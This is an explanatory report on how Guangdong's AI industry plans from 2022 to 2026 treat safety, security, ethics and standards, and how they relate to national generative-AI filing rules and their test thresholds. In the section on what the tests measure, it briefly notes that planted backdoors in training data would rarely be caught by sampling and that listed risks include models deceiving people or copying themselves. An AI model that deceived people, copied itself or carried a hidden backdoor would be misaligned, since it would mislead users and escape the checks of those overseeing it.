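# Safety, security and governance in Guangdong's AI industry plans

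## Which plans are these, who issued them, and what force do they have?

Guangdong, on China's southern coast beside Hong Kong and Macao, has the largest economy of any Chinese province. It accounts for about one-eighth of China's manufacturing and has over 1,600 core AI companies, according to a provincial official cited by Li and Zheng (2025) in *Guangdong unveils three-year AI manufacturing plan*. Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters in Shenzhen, one of the province's two biggest cities.

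Since 2022, Guangdong has built up its AI industry through a series of policy plans, six of which set the industry's general direction. Most of their text covers chips, computing power, data, subsidies and settings for using AI. They also include passages on safety, security, ethics and standards. What those passages can achieve depends on who issued the plan and on its legal rank.

### The industry department and the internet regulator

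The Guangdong Provincial Department of Industry and Information Technology (广东省工业和信息化厅, "the industry department") is the provincial counterpart of the national Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its job is to promote industry, which it does by inviting companies to apply for grants, convening experts to judge the applications, paying out the money and publicising successful projects. It also relays the ministry's requests to the cities. For example, its *关于开展2025年人工智能典型案例征集工作的通知* (2025), a notice marked urgent, passed on an MIIT call for model cases in AI chips, data centres, datasets and algorithms.

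The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, oversees AI services through a separate chain of command, with an office in each province. The CAC and these offices run filing (备案), a procedure that includes a security assessment. Certain public generative AI services must complete it before launch under the national Interim Measures of 2023. The industry department can refuse a company a grant, but it does not run the procedure that determines whether the company's chatbot may launch.

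### The six plans

The New Generation AI Innovation and Development Action Plan (2022–2025), or 2022 Action Plan, was meant to carry out national AI policy in Guangdong and raise the level of the province's AI industry. The industry department helped implement it. The department's 2023 call for exemplary uses of AI, *关于组织开展2023年广东省人工智能应用场景典型案例征集工作的通知*, lists implementing the plan as one of its purposes. The call does not name the plan's issuer, so it does not show whether the industry and science departments issued the plan jointly.

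Guangdong's provincial People's Government issued the Implementation Opinions on general-purpose AI (2023 Opinions) in November 2023, aiming to make the province the country's leading area for that industry by 2025. The government's name is part of the full title given in Xinhua's *广东探索打造大湾区数据特区* (2023). The text, which has 22 measures, appeared on the government's website on 13 November, according to Qiu's *Guangdong to establish national hub for the AI industry by 2025* (2023). Wang Yueqin, head of the provincial science and technology department, explained it to the press, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網. This suggests that the science department led the work, and neither Xinhua nor Qiu mentions the industry department.

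The General Office of the Guangdong Provincial Government issued the 2024 Measures, *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024), which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated in full into English. Their 45 items aim to spread AI through the whole economy, from chips and phones to courts and elder care. The General Office issued the document on 26 May 2024 as Yue Ban Han [2024] No. 88, according to InvestHK's *Various Measures on Empowering Industries and Business with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while CSET gives 6 June, the date on the government's website.

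CSET's translation of the 2024 Measures lists the General Office as sole author, and none of the 45 items mentions the industry department. The department may still have drafted the Measures, because a General Office (办公厅) is a government's central secretariat and commonly issues, in the government's name, texts that a specialist department has prepared. But the printed document does not show that the Measures are the industry department's plan.

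The industry department's role is easiest to trace in the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures, which use public money to strengthen research and companies in those two fields. GD Today's *Guangdong offers up to 50 mln yuan to boost AI and robotics* (2025) reports that the measures' 12 initiatives were announced on 1 April 2025. A later notice from the AI and robotics leading group office, *关于征集“机器人＋”典型应用场景的通知* (2025), confirms that the General Office issued these measures too. The industry department then wrote the funding rules with the provincial finance department. Those rules run from 1 September 2025 to the end of 2027, according to Jiemian's *Guangdong offers subsidies of up to 50m yuan for AI, robotics innovation*.

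The General Office issued the 2025 Manufacturing Plan on 21 October 2025, according to taibo.cn's *Guangdong* (2025). The plan covers 2025–2027 and aims to bring AI into factories on a large scale. Qu Xiaojie, deputy director of the industry department, presented it to the press the next day and promised companies and investors the department's support. The department is therefore the plan's public sponsor and one of its implementers.

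The latest of the six, the 2026 Application Plan, is also a General Office document. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on it on 22 April 2026. Its purpose is to extend AI to all areas, at all times and in all industries, through 63 applications in seven fields, according to HKTDC's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*. Neither account mentions a role for the industry department.

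The General Office issued four of the six plans, and the provincial government itself issued a fifth. The industry department publishes narrower texts under its own name, such as a September 2025 action plan for AI in the toy industry. *Guangdong* (2025), a short news item, covers that plan.

Other bodies have since issued their own plans. On 16 November 2026, twelve departments, led by the provincial data administration, issued a plan for the "token economy" (tokens are the small units of text that language models process), as Wu (2026) reported in *一图读懂《广东省促进词元经济高质量发展行动计划（2026—2027年）》*. The next day, the General Office issued a five-year plan for "Digital Guangdong", according to Huang (2026) in *从“数字广东”到“数智广东”，广东明确“十五五”跃迁路线*.

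### What a plan can and cannot do

China's Legislation Law sets the ranks of public documents. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, ties the power to punish to a document's rank.

| Type of document | Who makes it | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|
| National law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | All kinds; only a law can create a crime |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the national cabinet | All administrative penalties except detention |
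| Local regulation (地方性法规) | A local people's congress or its standing committee | Administrative penalties except detention and loss of a business licence |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A national ministry or agency | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines |
| Policy plan | A government, its General Office or a department | None |

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, and Guangdong's Digital Economy Promotion Regulations of July 2021 are a local regulation. All six AI plans belong in the bottom row. The 2024 Measures, the only one of the six with a full translation, contain no penalties. In item 40, the General Office instead committed to "study and promote the formulation of regulations" on trustworthy AI products, so the binding rules are still to be written.

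English translations use "measures" for two different Chinese words. *Banfa* (办法), in the title of the national Interim Measures, usually marks a set of rules, while *cuoshi* (措施), in the title of Guangdong's 2024 document, usually marks a list of policy steps. As a result, Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on several measures for enabling various industries with artificial intelligence* (2024), an entry in an international database of digital regulation, classifies the 2024 Measures as a "design requirement" in force, although they contain no requirement that a company could breach.

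Within the government, though, a plan has real force. It sets targets against which superiors can judge officials, and it assigns work. For example, the Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's draft *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）* is the provincial capital's plan for carrying out the 2023 Opinions. It offers up to 10 million yuan to large new computing centres and lists in brackets the four city bureaus responsible for delivering this.

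The plans put pressure on companies only through money. In August 2025, the industry department's *关于开展2026年支持推动人工智能赋能新型工业化标杆项目入库的通知* (2025) invited applications for grants under the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures. A finished industrial AI project could recover up to 30% of its eligible costs, normally between 3 and 8 million yuan. Each applicant had to sign a pledge that its AI met the safety and compliance requirements of national law, that its data and base models came from lawful sources, and that it protected intellectual property and personal information. Applicants also agreed that if they broke the pledge, they would repay the full grant and lose access to such funds for five years.

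That is a sanction of a sort, but it applies only to companies that seek the grant, and only because they signed the pledge. For outright fraud, the department pointed to an existing national regulation on fiscal offences, since it could not create a penalty itself. The grant scheme also excludes companies under Shenzhen's jurisdiction, though the city may copy it. The pledge therefore does not bind AI companies in Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent are based.

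A plan is also easy to revoke. In April 2025 the provincial government withdrew three older policy documents, including a 2018 scheme for the industrial internet, by a simple decision (*关于废止一批文件的决定*, 2025). From that day they were no longer a "basis for administration" (行政管理依据). As the phrase suggests, such documents guide what officials do.

### Who coordinates the departments

Because the plans involve many departments, the province relies on leading groups (领导小组), which are cross-department committees led by senior officials. A leading group can decide which department does what, but it cannot make law.

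Under item 39 of the 2024 Measures, the provincial leading group for high-quality development of manufacturing is the coordinator, with an expert advisory committee to study problems. The Science and Technology Commission of the provincial Communist Party committee ranks above the leading group and gives overall guidance. The commission also issues plans. In June 2026 it published one on AI for scientific research and provided for a task team under its own direction, as Zhong (2026) reported in *广东印发AI赋能科研省级专项方案 打造全球人工智能赋能科学研究前沿阵地*.

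By April 2025 AI and robotics had their own leading group, whose office does the daily work. On 19 April, to carry out the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures, the office published *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025), a list of 30 types of AI application in manufacturing, education, medicine and safety. The office told the departments in charge of each sector to open up such applications and promised to match suppliers with customers.

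The office appears to be part of the industry department, or at least to work through it. Applicants answering the office's call for uses of robots had to submit their forms on the department's website. The department's September 2025 grant notice, *关于组织2025年人工智能与机器人领域专精特新“小巨人”企业项目入库工作的通知* (2025), lists an "AI and robotics task team" among the department's contacts. The April list went to the group's member departments but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether the CAC's provincial office is a member.

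### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. CSET's translators explain this in a footnote to the 2024 Measures and say they chose between "safety", "security" and "safety and security" case by case. The distinction in the English version therefore comes from the translators, not the Chinese text.

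A larger problem is that *anquan* doesn't specify what needs protecting, or from what. Two official lists of AI applications, 18 months apart, each have a heading that translates roughly as "AI + safety". In the 2023 call, the heading covers making AI itself safe by testing models for accuracy, fairness and robustness, defending them against poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, and dealing with false or infringing output. In the April 2025 list, it covers using AI to protect people, with cameras that check whether workers are wearing hard hats, sensors that detect gas leaks and robots that search rubble for survivors. Xinhua's *South China's Guangdong unveils series of AI application scenarios* (2025) calls the 2025 field simply "safety", which a reader who follows AI policy could easily take to mean the safety of AI itself.

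National policy also uses *anquan* to describe dependable access to things like chips. The January 2026 opinions on AI in manufacturing, *“人工智能+制造”专项行动实施意见* (2026), set a goal of *anquan* and reliable supply of core AI technology by 2027. The same paragraph calls for better *anquan* governance, which concerns the risks of AI.

Chinese officials also sometimes specify what they mean by *anquan*. In the declaration attached to the September 2025 grant notice, companies state that they have had no major *anquan* accident, and the department added in brackets that this includes network and data security. Few passages in the plans include such a clarification. In the 2024 Measures, item 16 concerns the *anquan* of wheelchairs and bath aids, item 32 that of food inspection, policing and mines, and item 41 that of large AI models. A count of the word "safety" in the English version combines all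 these uses.

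## What do the plans say about safety, security, ethics and standards?

The 2024 Measures cover the safety of AI itself only briefly, in items 39 to 41. These items are part of the closing chapter, "Assurance Measures", which also deals with funding, patents, training and academic conferences.

### Items 39 to 41 of the 2024 Measures

None of these passages names the body that has to act. Chinese policy texts usually leave out the subject of such sentences, and CSET's translators supply "we must". The leading group that coordinates the Measures is presumably responsible for them. The passages also have no deadlines, though no item in the closing chapter has one.

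In item 39, the General Office supports "inclusive and prudent fault tolerance and error correction mechanisms". In Chinese policy, "fault tolerance" (容错) usually means sparing people punishment for honest mistakes they make while trying something new, rather than the engineering sense of a system that keeps working when a part fails. The 2025 AI and Robotics Measures, whose Chinese text the trade site Laoyaoba reprinted, use the term this way. Item 9 sets up an investment fund with a "fault tolerance" mechanism that exempts people from liability if they did their duty and followed the rules. "Inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) is a stock phrase for regulating new industries lightly at first.

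Item 39 most likely promises leniency to officials, companies or both. It does not specify which mistakes qualify or how much harm a mistake can do and still be excused. "Error correction" could do more for safety, because someone would have to notice a fault and fix it, but the item contains no procedure for reporting incidents or withdrawing a faulty product.

In item 40, the province promised to study rules that would affect companies that supply "trustworthy AI products and services". The General Office did not define "trustworthy". Elsewhere in the Measures the word describes spaces for sharing data (item 5) and a feature of virtual-reality technology (item 18), so it could refer to accuracy, resistance to attack, privacy or something else. One city in the province, Shenzhen, already had binding rules. In August 2022 the standing committee of its people's congress passed regulations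 on promoting the AI industry, which include a chapter on governance principles and measures. They took effect on 1 November 2022, about 19 months before the province promised to study its own rules.

Under item 41, the most concrete, the province is to speed up the release of standards, rules and tools for "large-model safety compliance certification". Certification normally means that an independent body tests a product against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. A working scheme would need a list of harms to test for, a way to test for each and a pass mark, but item 41 includes none of these and does not identify a certifier. It is also unclear whether certification would be voluntary or what would happen to a model that failed.

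The same sentence covers performance evaluation and "lightweight technology", meaning methods for shrinking models to run on phones and cheap chips. Officials could therefore deliver part of item 41 by issuing a standard for model compression. Companies are to help write the standards. This is common practice because they know the technology best, but it gives them a say in the tests their own models must pass. The item also promises "institutional norms" for the healthy and safe development of AI, without specifying what they would contain.

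### Three uses of *anquan*

In the English text of the 2024 Measures, the words "safe", "safety", "secure" and "security" appear 15 times across the 45 items. Only two of the 15 uses, both in item 41, concern the safety of AI itself. Six are in item 32, which covers food inspection, policing and similar work. The table sorts the passages by subject, whether or not they contain one of the four words.

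| Use | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI itself safe | 40, 41 | Rules for trustworthy products; safety certification of large models |
| Using AI to protect the public | 30, 32 | Warnings of urban hazards; food and drug inspection; policing; natural disasters; gas lines, bridges and mines |
| Securing the supply of technology | 6 | "Independently controllable" large models |
| Other everyday uses | 1, 13, 16, 18, 20, 22 | Security monitoring; safe travel; care equipment; virtual reality; building sites; high-precision maps |

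A keyword count would also miss relevant passages, because items 6 and 40 contain none of the four words. In item 6, "independently controllable" (自主可控) means that China controls the technology and foreign suppliers cannot cut it off. A reader from AI safety research could misread the phrase, because control in that field means keeping an AI system within limits that people set. Item 4, which sets a target of 50% coverage for "autonomous AI software" by 2027, could also be misread. The Chinese word for "autonomous" here is probably 自主 again, which in such texts usually means home-grown. If so, the target concerns Chinese software, not software that acts by itself.

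Under item 32, Guangdong's food inspectors and police are to rely more on AI, and under item 31, its courts are to have software that warns when a verdict deviates from the norm. Unreliable AI could harm people in these settings, but no item requires AI to be certified under item 41 before it is used there.

The province's April 2025 list of AI applications has the same gap, as no entry sets a limit on missed dangers or false alarms. Its five entries under "AI + safety" include sensors that predict equipment failure from vibration, temperature and pressure, cameras that spot people smoking in hazardous areas, and wearable devices that track workers' locations. For emergencies, the list proposes models that predict how a fire will spread and drones with thermal cameras.

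The list's education entries recommend cameras that monitor pupils' expressions and body language in class, and software that infers emotions from faces and voices. They set no conditions on consent or privacy for either. The European Union's AI Act bans inferring emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### How the provisions changed from 2022 to 2026

A search found full texts of only the 2024 Measures and the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures. Evidence on the other four plans comes from official notices and news summaries, which may omit topics that the plans cover.

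For the 2022 Action Plan, the best evidence is the industry department's 2023 call for model cases, issued to help carry out the plan. The department listed "safety assurance" (安全保障) among the fields in which it wanted examples. It wanted successful products to publicise, and its criteria were innovation, practical value and good market prospects.

The parts of the 2023 Opinions that Xinhua reported mainly concern security of supply. The province planned to develop its own AI chips and the tools for programming them, and to build an "independently controllable" system of AI hardware and software. It also proposed a "data special zone", in which Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao would work out common rules for data flows. Xinhua presented the zone as a way to promote the industry, though such rules could also protect personal data.

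The firmest comparison is between the two full texts, which the General Office issued less than a year apart.

| Subject | 2024 Measures | 2025 AI and Robotics Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Support "fault tolerance and error correction" (item 39) | Explore "regulatory sandboxes" (item 12) |
| Legislation | Study and promote rules on trustworthy AI products and services (item 40) | Speed up legislation on AI and robotics (item 12) |
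| Certification | Release standards and tools for certifying large models (item 41) | Support platforms that test and certify AI and robots (item 12) |
| Ethics | No mention | One of the subjects of certification (item 12) |
| Safety research | No mention | Build a joint laboratory for generative AI (item 12) |
| Standards | Help companies take part in writing them (item 41) | Pay organisations that lead the writing of them (item 10) |

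In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This is more specific than the "fault tolerance" of 2024, and it could produce evidence about risks before a product spreads. But item 12 doesn't specify which rules officials might relax or what data companies would have to report. Its stated aim is an environment for innovation and "bold trial and error" (大胆试错). A policy plan also cannot suspend national rules.

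The later plan shifts the emphasis in certification from writing standards to building platforms that can apply them. It also widens the scope from large models to AI and robots in general, which matters because a robot can injure someone directly. The platforms are to assess "safety risks" and "ethics and morality" (伦理道德). This is the only mention of ethics in either plan. It gives no principle, such as fairness or human oversight, for judging a product, so a company could pay for an ethics certificate without anyone having defined what it certifies.

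The promise to legislate became stronger but vaguer. The wording changed from "study and promote" to "speed up", but the reference to trustworthy products disappeared, and item 12 gives the law's purpose as an "institutional guarantee" for the industry's development. A law with that purpose could still contain safety duties. Shenzhen's regulations, for example, are also an industry promotion law by title but include a governance chapter.

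Item 3 of the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures assigns responsibility more clearly than anything in the 2024 text. Whoever manages a sector also manages the use of AI in it (管行业管人工智能应用), so health officials would answer for AI in hospitals and transport officials for AI on the roads. The wording appears to follow a principle in China's Work Safety Law that whoever manages a sector must manage its safety. Because item 3 is about expanding AI applications, it gives sector authorities a duty to promote AI and perhaps also to supervise it.

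Money for standards was also new. An organisation that leads the writing of a standard can receive up to 500,000 yuan for an international standard, 300,000 for a national one and 150,000 for one that covers a single industry. An organisation that hosts the secretariat of an international standards committee can receive up to 1 million yuan. These grants do not depend on the subject, so a standard for robot joints qualifies for as much as one for testing whether a model gives dangerous advice. Under item 7, the province also subsidises up to 30% of the running costs of open-source communities, to a maximum of 8 million yuan each. Their services may include test datasets and the evaluation of large models. The item does not specify whether the evaluations should measure safety or only performance.

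The laboratory is the promise with the clearest result. A joint laboratory for generative AI safety and development opened in September 2025 in Hetao, a technology zone on Shenzhen's border with Hong Kong, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025). It is almost certainly the laboratory promised in item 12, because the names closely match. The Chinese name in item 12 is ambiguous, since 安全发展 can mean "safety and development" or "safe development". The opening shows that the province acted on this part of the plan within months, but it does not show what research the laboratory does.

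The 2025 Manufacturing Plan also provides for testing, but apparently mainly to make the technology work in practice. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025) describes an emphasis on specialised models for industries such as electronics, home appliances, cars and robotics. To get these models into factories, the province supports pilot bases in Shenzhen and Dongguan, where companies can try out models and adapt them to existing systems, as taibo.cn reported. It also backs training grounds in Guangzhou and Shenzhen for "tailored" intelligence, probably a mistranslation of 具身, "embodied", the usual Chinese term for AI in robots. Trials at these sites could also reveal dangerous faults.

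The best evidence on safety in the 2026 Application Plan concerns cars. The province encourages carmakers to seek approval for models with level 3 automated driving and to test them on public roads, according to a news flash from GMT8 Press. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. Approval is a safety check because a carmaker needs it before putting such a model on the road, and the plan's role is to encourage companies to apply. HKTDC lists computing power, data and talent as the areas where the plan increases support.

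### Data protection, alignment and loss of control

Neither full text has a provision on data security or personal privacy. Privacy appears in the 2024 Measures as a product feature in item 15, under which AI computers are to learn their users' habits and keep what they learn on the device, not in the cloud. But under item 34, shops are to build profiles of consumers from their purchases, with no privacy condition. Applicants for the province's industrial AI funding must sign a pledge that includes data conditions. The industry department's advance notice for the same funding also excludes applicants that have had a major quality, safety or environmental accident in the past three years.

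Neither text mentions alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. Neither mentions testing models for deception or for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Several items present greater autonomy as an advantage. Item 12 of the 2024 Measures, for example, supports "highly autonomous" unmanned ships and submarines. A certification standard under item 41 could cover loss of control, but the wording does not require it to.

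### Guangzhou's draft plan for 2024–2026

City plans might make vague provincial wording concrete. The Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's draft, written to carry out the 2023 Opinions, does this in part. Its section on supervising AI lists four areas of risk: network security, data security, the ethics of science and technology, and employment. The city would set up mechanisms to prevent and respond to risks in these areas, and would act against illegal conduct. The draft makes the city's justice bureau and science bureau responsible. Items 39 to 41 of the 2024 Measures do not list risks or assign a responsible department.

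The draft is much less specific about what the two bureaus should do. It has no deadline, budget or planned rule for supervision, and supervision is again to be "inclusive and prudent". The draft does not list the city's industry bureau or internet regulator among the responsible bodies, although the industry bureau publishes a guide to filing and registration for AI companies.

Item 16 of the draft is titled "AI governance and standard-setting". Under it, the city would support "social experiments" with AI, which usually means studying its effects in real settings, and would encourage companies and universities to help write standards. The rest of the item is about industrial statistics, such as deciding which companies count as part of the AI industry and tracking its growth, so the statistics bureau is one of the three bodies in charge.

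The draft is most specific about financial incentives. A company whose large model has completed filing can receive up to 1.5 million yuan if the model has at least five commercial uses and contracts worth over 10 million yuan. This encourages companies to complete filing, but the size of the reward depends on sales, not on how safe the model is. Companies can also receive up to 500,000 yuan for reaching level 3 of a national standard for managing data. They can get vouchers worth up to 3 million yuan a year for renting computing power, but the draft explicitly excludes spending on security services. The draft also sets one firm technical limit, which is that new computing centres may use at most 1.3 times as much electricity in total as their computing equipment uses.

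The meaning of *anquan* also varies in the draft. It refers to "secure and controllable" computing centres in item 2, supply chain security in item 5, and the lawful handling of shared data in item 15.

The draft was released for public comment with its effective date blank, so its wording may have changed before adoption. Guangzhou later issued another AI industry plan, in March 2026, which aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach over 90% penetration by 2030, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals* (2026).

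## How do the plans connect to national rules and the filing of AI models?

Guangzhou's draft plan would reward companies for completing the filing of their AI models, but the duty to file comes from national rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August that year. These measures are the main binding rules behind what Guangdong's plans promote.

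### Who the Interim Measures cover

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A Guangdong factory that runs a language model on its own production line does not have to file it, so much of what the 2025 Manufacturing Plan promotes falls outside the rules. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house does not have to file it either.

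Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that this focus on service providers is friendly to innovation, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025). They also recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models, because people could misuse open-source ones in extremely dangerous ways.

Providers must train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. They are responsible for a model's output as if they had produced it themselves. They must also protect what users type, handle complaints and take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the regulator. Illegal content includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and calls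 to overthrow the state.

Penalties come mostly from national laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't set a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

### Filing and registration

Filing applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules about platforms where people can express opinions or organise. Regulators have read it broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The procedure has four steps:

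1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers against a published standard and writes a self-assessment.
2. It applies to the CAC office in its province. The application includes the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it with other departments.
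4. If the service passes, the CAC gives it a filing number and adds it to a public list.

Registration (登记) is for services that directly call a model that has already been filed, usually through a programming interface. The local CAC office handles it. Because the call must be direct, a company that retrains a filed model on its own data would probably have to file the result. Once a service is online, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

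English sources often call both procedures "registration". Algorithms also have a separate filing under rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023), which Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun describe in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A chatbot company may need to file both its algorithm and its model.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A company launches a service on its own model | A company builds an app on a model already filed |
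| Who reviews it | Provincial CAC office, then the CAC | Local CAC office |
| China, end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| China, 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |
| Guangdong | 266 (24 November 2026) | 108 (20 October 2026) |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 totals, and the October 2026 totals come from the CAC. For Guangdong, Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives the filings, and National Business Daily's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives the registrations. Both Guangdong articles cite the provincial CAC office.

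Guangdong has roughly a fifth of the country's filed services but only about a ninth of the registered ones. Beijing registered 106 services in one batch in November 2026, nearly as many as Guangdong had registered in total by the previous month. The gap could mean more Guangdong companies build their own models, or that the local offices apply the procedure differently.

The filing system has grown quickly since March 2024, when 117 services had completed filing nationally. Filings also increased during 2026. The CAC announced 48 new filings for January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 for September and October. The totals don't include failed applications, so they are of little use in judging how strict the reviewers are.

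The newer filings include different kinds of product. Three of the 133 services run on mobile phones. In November 2026, X Square Robot (自变量机器人) completed filing in Guangdong for a model that controls robots, the first general-purpose model of this kind to complete filing in the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nine Guangdong cities), according to Southcn's *大湾区首家通用具身智能大模型完成备案* (2026). But filing was designed for services that produce content, and its standard tests offer little evidence about whether a robot will move safely around people.

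### What the tests measure

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples of the training data, and at least 96% must pass. Software must also screen at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. Companies may not use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

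The company must also test the model's answers. It prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

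The 31 risks range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, stolen trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The same assessment therefore serves both political censorship and consumer protection, and a pass does not show how well a model did on each.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common problems but far too small to find rare ones. If 4% of the data is bad, the sample result will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure. If one item in 100,000 contains a planted backdoor, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 4%. The document lists other risks that companies should pay attention to, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and misuse for malware or biological weapons, but it has no test or pass mark for them.

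A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced the 2024 document as the benchmark. It came into force on 1 November 2025 and broadly keeps the same approach. "GB/T" standards are recommended, so companies are normally free to ignore them. In practice, a company that wants to complete filing has little choice but to follow this one, because reviewers judge applications against it.

### Where the province comes in

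The safety provisions of the 2024 Measures and the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures do not set up a filing procedure, and none of the six plans has the legal rank to add to companies' duties under national law. The industry department's grant pledge comes closest to an extra obligation, but its safety clause mostly repeats what national law already requires.

The province's clearest support for filing is in a different document, its 2025 work programme for digital government, which the Government Services and Data Management Bureau issued, not the industry department. One of its 50 tasks is to support companies and institutions in developing, filing and using large models, according to Southcn's *Launching the "Robot+" action*. The summary does not mention a subsidy or a faster review. It mentions a "green channel" for key projects in AI and robotics, but not for filing applications.

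Companies can get practical help from the Greater Bay Area laboratory for generative AI safety, which opened in September 2025. The provincial CAC office leads it with the Guangdong branch of CNCERT/CC, China's national cybersecurity emergency response team. Companies, universities, research institutes and media organisations helped found it. Qi Jiayin, a Guangzhou University professor and one of the laboratory's experts, told reporters that many companies struggle with the required safety assessments. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, Qi described the laboratory as a shared compliance service that lowers companies' costs and frees money for research and development. Members also plan to develop common standards.

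The laboratory therefore helps companies pass assessment at least as much as it does research. This could improve safety if companies find real faults while preparing, but a company might learn to pass the tests without making its model much safer. The provincial CAC office also carries out the first review of filings, so the same body helps applicants and judges them. The favourable account comes from people involved in the laboratory and does not include results such as faults found or models rejected.

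At the opening, officials counted 92 "registered" services in Guangdong, the second-highest number in China. "Registered" probably means filed. If so, the number nearly tripled in the next 14 months, though many other things could explain the rise.

### An example: a chatbot from Guangzhou

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou wants to launch a public chatbot for everyday questions. If it has trained its own model, it must complete filing before launch. If it connects its app to a model that another company has filed, it only needs to register with the local CAC office. Either way, it must meet the duties in the Interim Measures and display the model's number. Since September 2025, separate national rules have also required it to label AI-generated content.

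A chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner would face further national rules. Xie, Ren and Zhou's survey includes measures issued in 2026 for "anthropomorphic interaction" services, meaning AI that imitates a person. One such service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

If the start-up were in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) would also require it to write ethical and security norms into its staff code and train staff in them (Article 69). It would have to assess how the chatbot might harm national interests, public security, commerce or personal rights (Article 72), which is broader than checking training data and answers. If the service involved the public interest, the company would have to explain its algorithm in terms the public can understand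 (Article 71).

Under Shenzhen's regulations, supervision also depends on risk. High-risk applications need an assessment in advance, while others need only disclosure beforehand and monitoring afterwards (Article 66). The article does not define "high-risk" and leaves the details to the city government, so the start-up could not tell from the text whether its chatbot is high-risk.

The penalties are weak relative to the duties. Article 72 bans discrimination, privacy violations and products that endanger health, but it sets no fines of its own and leaves penalties to the Civil Code and other existing laws. Article 65 creates a municipal ethics committee to assess companies and gives its daily work to the city's industry bureau, which Article 6 also puts in charge of developing the AI industry.

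Under the provincial plans, the start-up could help write standards, seek certification once a scheme exists, or apply for a grant if it has a suitable industrial project. It does not have to do any of these to launch. Guangzhou's draft plan would also pay it a reward after filing if its sales were high enough.

Guangzhou may soon have binding rules of its own. In August 2026 the city published a revised draft of an AI promotion regulation for comment. The draft would set up a centre to coach companies through filing and testing, according to Cao and Guo (2026) in *广州拟为人工智能立法*. It would also ban operating AI for driving, medical support or similar uses without an effective way to intervene for safety. This comes closer to requiring human control than anything in the 2024 Measures.

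Another clause forbids "causing AI to generate false information". Read literally, this would cover ordinary chatbot errors, but the drafters presumably mean deliberate misuse. The city planned a third reading and vote for October 2026, according to Yicai's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026).

The province has also promised legislation. On 13 September 2026, Southcn ran a headline inviting comments on a Guangdong regulation that would create a framework for AI development. The regulation could be the promised provincial law or the Guangzhou draft, which was open for comment until 18 September.

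### National policy since 2024

Like Guangdong's plans, several national documents since 2024 promise rules without creating duties for companies. In October 2025, for example, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concluded that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

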